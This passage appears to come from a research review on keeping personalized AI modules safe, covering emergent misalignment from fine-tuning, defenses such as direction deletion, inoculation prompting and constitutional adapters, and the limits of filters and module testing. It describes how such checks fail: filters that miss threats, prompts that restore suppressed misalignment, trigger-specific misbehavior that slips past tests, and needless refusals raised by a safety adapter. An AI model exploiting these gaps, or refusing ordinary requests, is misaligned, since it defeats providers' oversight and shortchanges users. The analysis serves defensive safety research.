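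Of these differences, we know least about how rank affects the spread of preferences. The most extreme results come from GPT-4.1, which researchers can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without seeing how the training works. The open-model experiments used LoRA. Arora and colleagues used rank 4, and Terry and Hunter and colleagues used rank 32, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show an effect of rank. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the relationship between learning and spread was nearly the same at every rank they tried. A provider shouldn't expect a lower-rank adapter to confine a preference that a higher-rank one would spread.

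Finally, laboratory data is more consistent than people's views are. The right-leaning economics answers never mention crime or the environment, so nothing in them kept the model from adopting the views that usually go with them. A real supporter of low taxes may have written at length in favor of prison reform, and an adapter trained on those posts is less likely to adopt the stereotype. By this reasoning, preferences should spread most for users who have written little, or about only one thing. Graham and colleagues got about three quarters of the usual political shift from 62 answers about portfolios, forecasts and pricing. A woman who uses her assistant only for her business might give it no more text than that, and it could then answer her questions about crime with opinions she has never held.

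## Ways to keep a personal module within limits

If a user's assistant picks up political opinions from her pricing advice, she has done nothing wrong, and her provider can't rely on her to notice. The provider could change how her module trains, restrict what any user's module can express, or test each module before loading it. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but mostly with insecure code and bad advice as training data rather than one person's writing.

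### Deleting a direction during training

Broad misalignment seems to depend on a few directions in a model's activations, so a provider could delete those directions while training the module. When Nadaf deleted the directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one during training, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of the 83 groups of test questions. The deleted directions overlap with one that represents the model's ordinary assistant character, so the deletion might have worked only by disrupting that character. However, the misalignment rate was still zero when Nadaf left the overlapping part in place.

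The same deletion had almost no effect when Nadaf applied it to the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This version kept the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the reckless directions, but the model could still use those directions in its activations. Other weight changes evidently led to the same behavior. In finished adapters, only about 0.3% of the weight change lay along the reckless directions, so the restriction had little to remove. The comparison isn't exact, because the first experiment trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix and the second on only two. But it suggests that restricting an adapter's weight changes is a poor substitute for controlling the model's activations.

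Deleting the directions from the activations has a serious drawback. In Nadaf's experiment, the score for how well the model had learned to give bad advice on the training topic fell from 0.902 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improves all the answers automatically lowers it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the model lost its misalignment or its ability to portray any bad character. If the method worked on the man's module, it would probably remove his contempt for women everywhere, including from the political arguments where he wants it, rather than confine it to those arguments.

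The provider would also have to know which directions to delete. Nadaf's came from descriptions of recklessness, and contempt may lie elsewhere.

Drake and Eberstadt preserved more of the narrow behavior by removing a single direction. They trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code with the misalignment direction removed from the later layers, then tested the model with nothing removed. It gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead and 4.75% after ordinary training. It still wrote insecure code almost as often as the model trained with a random direction removed (8.0% versus 10.4%). Each figure comes from one training run.

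A method that sounds similar raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. While fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the misalignment direction from its activations. Misalignment increased in all three training runs. Subtracting a random direction instead left it between 15% and 20%.

This could happen because the weights learn to offset the subtraction. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires the activations to have a component t along the misalignment direction. If the provider subtracts c throughout training, the weights must supply t + c, and the model is left with t + c when the subtraction stops. Adding c during training should instead leave t − c. When Kaczér and colleagues added a direction for evil during training, average misalignment across four datasets fell from 18.8% to 0.8%. If the provider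 deletes the component, the result is zero whatever the weights supply, so they have nothing to compensate for.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is obvious. However, they subtracted the direction in the case that backfired, while Nadaf deleted it and succeeded with openly bad advice. Whether the direction is subtracted or deleted may matter as much as the data, though the two experiments also differed in model size and fine-tuning method.

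### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the unwanted behavior is wanted. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to the insecure coding examples describing the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. They then tested the model without the note. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. With the note, insecure code is what the user asked for, so the model can fit the examples without changing its general character. Consistent with this, training with the note barely moved the activations along the misalignment direction.

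The model also learned less of the narrow behavior. About 10% of its coherent code was insecure, down from 28%. This would help someone who wants an assistant that writes like the man but without his contempt. The provider could label his contemptuous posts with a note that contempt was requested, then leave the note out when he uses the assistant. His module could still learn about his prose from those posts, which it couldn't if the provider deleted them. But if he wants the contempt in political arguments, the provider would have to restore the note for those requests. In either case, somebody has to find the contemptuous posts first.

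Kaczér and colleagues used a cruder version that avoids this work. They trained the model under a fixed instruction telling it that it was an evil, malicious assistant. On Qwen2.5-7B, this only cut average misalignment from 18.8% to 11.5%. It was more effective on the 32-billion-parameter model, but it also interfered with learning the narrow behavior there.

Inoculation may be a weak safeguard because users also write prompts. Nadaf edited a model's weights to suppress misalignment, but the model's preference for misaligned answers returned when it was given a prompt like the ones used for inoculation. A user who wants the misaligned behavior may therefore find a prompt that brings it back.

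### Defenses for a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can't study each dataset by hand, so Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses it could apply to every job. They wanted one that would prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn what the customer's data teaches, even if that is narrowly harmful, a goal close to containment by topic.

Rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B were trained on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over these four datasets, with one training run for each.

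| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training topic | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Adding an "evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
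| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The selected data did best overall. To choose it, the researchers took harmless questions and answers and measured each answer's average loss per token under an aligned model, L₀, and under several deliberately misaligned models, L₁. They ranked the answers by

(L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with an unusually low L₀ from dominating the list. A high score means that a misaligned model would be much less likely to give that answer, so training on it should push against misalignment. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. They never chose data with the help of a model trained on the dataset they were defending against, which matters for a provider that can't know what its next customer will bring.

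The divergence penalty also blocked ordinary learning in one of two tests. In that test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the divergence penalty, the model learned nothing, because the right answers were too unlike its original behavior. The other defenses did no harm in this test. In the second test, which used questions in Faroese, a language the model knew little about, even the divergence penalty did no harm.

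A divergence penalty could restrict users with unusual preferences the most. These users also fare badly when they must share a small set of components. Computing the penalty on other topics, as Soligo and Turner's team did, should reduce this problem, but it would still restrict any preference a user wants applied to every topic.

For reinforcement learning, the choice of defense mattered more. A small Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school math when trained normally. When the researchers added the evil direction during training, it finished at 66% with a low strength and 38% with the strength used elsewhere. Harmless data and inoculation did not reduce its final accuracy. A provider that trains a policy on a user's reward model would have reason to avoid the evil direction, even though it produced the lowest misalignment in the table.

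Adding 5% of selected data increases training by about 5%. The provider also has to score the candidate data once, by running it through the aligned model and each of the misaligned ones. The added computation is small enough to do this for every user, and the same data could serve them all. The personal module stays as separate and removable as before. But the method's effect on personal opinions is unknown. It selects answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, and a model that leans right on criminal justice may readily give most of them. A model trained on mixed data can also do well on standard questions but misbehave in contexts that resemble the harmful examples, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with fish recipes.

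### Repairing a finished module

If a module is faulty, the provider may want to remove the fault and keep the rest. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of finished models, and none worked. For example, subtracting the reckless directions from an adapter's weight change did not reduce misalignment. This is to be expected if those directions make up only 0.3% of the weight change.

Another edit removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added them back to the activations at increasing strength to see when misalignment would return. It returned at the same strength as in the original model, whereas a real fix should have raised the strength required. Removing the directions from a trained model's activations as it wrote its answers reduced misalignment by only about 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%).

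A provider that finds a fault can always delete the module and train another, but it can't count on repairing the one it has.

### Testing a shared space in advance

A provider could use the same components for everyone and set a few numbers for each user, instead of checking millions of separate modules. LINEUP fits eight numbers for each user, and Cai and colleagues used two weights in their reward model. Users stay separate as long as the provider freezes the shared components first. In principle, the provider could also test the full range of settings before anyone uses them.

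With two reward weights, testing the full range of settings is realistic. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest, so for best-of-n only the direction of the pair matters. The possible directions form a circle, and testing one setting per degree, with 800 answers each, would take 288,000 answers.

Even eight numbers allow too many combinations to test completely. With ten values for each number, there are 100 million combinations, and testing them all would require 80 billion answers, a hundred times as many as testing a million users' own settings. A space small enough to test completely may also be too small to hold much about anyone. On real users' choices, Cai and colleagues' method beat a common reward model by less than two percentage points.

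In a reward model like LoRe, where no weight can be negative, the provider only has to check that each of the K basis rewards scores a threat below a refusal. The same ranking then holds for every possible user, at least for that pair of answers. These checks are not enough for Cai and colleagues' formula, which allows negative weights. Suppose two basis rewards score the threat 2 points and 1 point below the refusal. For a user with weights of 1 and −3, the threat scores −2 + 3 = 1 point above the refusal. A provider that wanted this guarantee for every user would have to forbid negative weights, which would stop users from reversing a basis reward they dislike.

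Adapters offer no such shortcut, because their effects pass through many nonlinear layers. Two adapters that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Mixtures can also be safer than expected. When Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on a different kind of bad data, the sum moved the model towards misaligned answers less than three of the four did alone.

Some adapter systems deliberately allow less safe settings. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a hypernetwork that takes a set of safety policies and generates an adapter to enforce them. It is meant for services whose rules vary with a user's age, location or preferences. Each policy covers one kind of harm, such as harassment or misinformation, and the provider can switch it on or off. With every policy on, a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 97.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.0%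 before training. Switching a policy off generally made the model less safe in that category, though the drop was smaller for physical violence, which the original model already tended to refuse.

If a user could choose his own settings, he could switch off the policy on harassment. To keep personal settings from weakening safety, the provider would have to control that switch, as Kirk and colleagues' tiers require. The number of combinations also grows quickly as policies are added. Eight policies that can each be on or off give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which a provider could test. Twenty give more than a million, about as many as the personal modules a large service would have.

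### Safety rules that no user can change

Cai and colleagues note that their method does not enforce shared limits. As one remedy, they suggest combining the personal reward with a common safety model that filters or constrains unsafe answers.

A strong personal preference can outweigh a safety bonus. If a provider adds five points to the score of every safe answer, but a user's reward model scores a threat ten points above a safe answer, the threat still comes out five points ahead. A filter that rejects every answer below a safety threshold, whatever its personal reward, puts the shared rule above the user's preference. It can also cover modules of any kind, because it acts on the finished answer.

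Such a filter will still miss some threats. If it misses one threat in 50, and the policy writes a threat once in 10,000 drafts, a threat gets through once in 500,000 drafts. Under best-of-16, the man's reward model could raise that to at most about one in 31,000 responses. Training the policy on the filtered reward is riskier, because the policy can learn to write the kinds of threat the filter misses.

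The provider should keep the safety model separate from anything it fits to users, because Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning reward models on users' choices can make the models worse at judging safety. Even a perfect safety filter would do little to keep a user's values within particular topics, since it would probably pass a recipe with a remark about whose job it is to cook.

A provider could also put the shared rules into an adapter of their own. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations illustrating the principles in Claude's constitution. It wrote a similar collection from a handbook about careful work, which contained no moral content. They trained a rank-4 adapter on each and subtracted one from the other:

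W′ = W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Here C is the adapter trained on the constitution and K is the control. The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two collections share, such as format and tone. The result is a rank-8 adapter with about 426,000 parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model. The provider can change the adapter's strength, α, at any time without retraining.

Although the training data contained no jailbreaks, the adapter made the model about 30 percentage points better at resisting jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Written safety instructions helped much less. They also stopped working when a long unrelated text separated them from the attack, while the adapter remained effective. The control adapter made the model easier to jailbreak, another sign that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. Effects were generally smaller in the three other model families.

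The adapter raised the model's refusal rate by 10 to 18 percentage points on benchmarks of harmless requests designed to provoke needless refusals. It also made the model worse at coding and using tools. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising α only for a user or session that a monitor has flagged. This would spare most users these effects, but anyone flagged by mistake would get a less useful assistant.

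For personalization, the main gap is that Lowet and Kurzeja did not combine their adapter with a personal one. The two would add up to

W′ = W + B_u A_u + αΔ

where Δ is the difference between the constitution and control adapters, and B_u A_u is the user's own. Deleting the user's part would leave the shared rules intact, so removability would be unaffected. But nothing in the sum gives the rules priority. If the man's adapter pushes hard enough towards threats, it could outweigh them. Since adding adapters together can also weaken their effects, the provider would have to test the combination.

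### Testing every module

Hunter and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, because even training on a pleasant trait such as cooperation can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. As a possible shortcut, they also tried training a model on a harmful trait and treating the harmless traits that changed with it as warning signs. For supervised fine-tuning, this method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual effects.

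A short test provides little assurance. If a module misbehaves in 1% of its answers, independently each time, it will pass 100 test questions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 800 answers, the number that Drake and Eberstadt usually collected for each model, the probability falls to 0.0003. Testing a million modules this way would take 800 million answers, and a judge would have to score each one. Retesting every module after weekly updates would take more than 41 billion answers a year.

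Even in a test of 800 answers, a module that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers would have a 45% chance of giving no bad answers and passing. The provider also can't reject every module that gives a single bad answer, because that would exclude nearly half of the harmless ones. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model gave misaligned answers about 0.08% of the time before any fine-tuning. A module with the same rate would have a 47% chance of giving at least one bad answer in 800. Allowing three bad answers would reduce these false alarms to about 0.4%, but a module that misbehaves 1% of the time would then have about a 4% chance of passing.

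These calculations assume that the test questions are a fair sample of what the user will ask. Drake and Eberstadt's 800 answers came from only eight questions. If the man's module gives sneering answers only when he mentions his wife's birthday, more answers to those eight questions would not reveal it.

The provider could save money by testing a random sample of modules. Testing a thousand modules would take only 800,000 answers and would give a good idea of how often the training method produces a bad module. It would not show whether any particular untested module is safe. If 1% of all modules were bad, the provider would expect to find about ten in the sample, and almost 10,000 more would still be in use.

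Drake and Eberstadt propose a check that takes less compute. It measures how strongly the training loss still depends on the misalignment direction after training. In their 32-billion-parameter models, the check correctly ranked four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the signal was weak for bad medical advice, even though training on that advice misaligned about a quarter of the model's answers. A provider relying on the check could have approved that model.

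Standard tests may also miss risks that vary by user. In *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of work on personalized models, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) object that researchers evaluate safety as if it were the same for everyone. Information about medication doses may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone considering an overdose. They cite an evaluation across seven sensitive subjects in which giving models information about the user improved safety scores by 43.2%. They also complain that researchers usually study personalization methods one at a time, while a real service may combine an adapter with stored memories and a profile in the prompt.

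This objection applies more to some harms than others. A threat to a woman the man knows is harmful whatever his circumstances, and the provider can test everyone's module with the same questions about threats. Whether his assistant should agree with his account of a quarrel, or encourage him to stop taking a medicine, depends on facts about him. To test for such harms, the provider would have to write questions that fit his circumstances and compare his assistant's answers with and without the module. That doubles the number of answers and requires the provider to use sensitive information about him, possibly including some he never chose to share.
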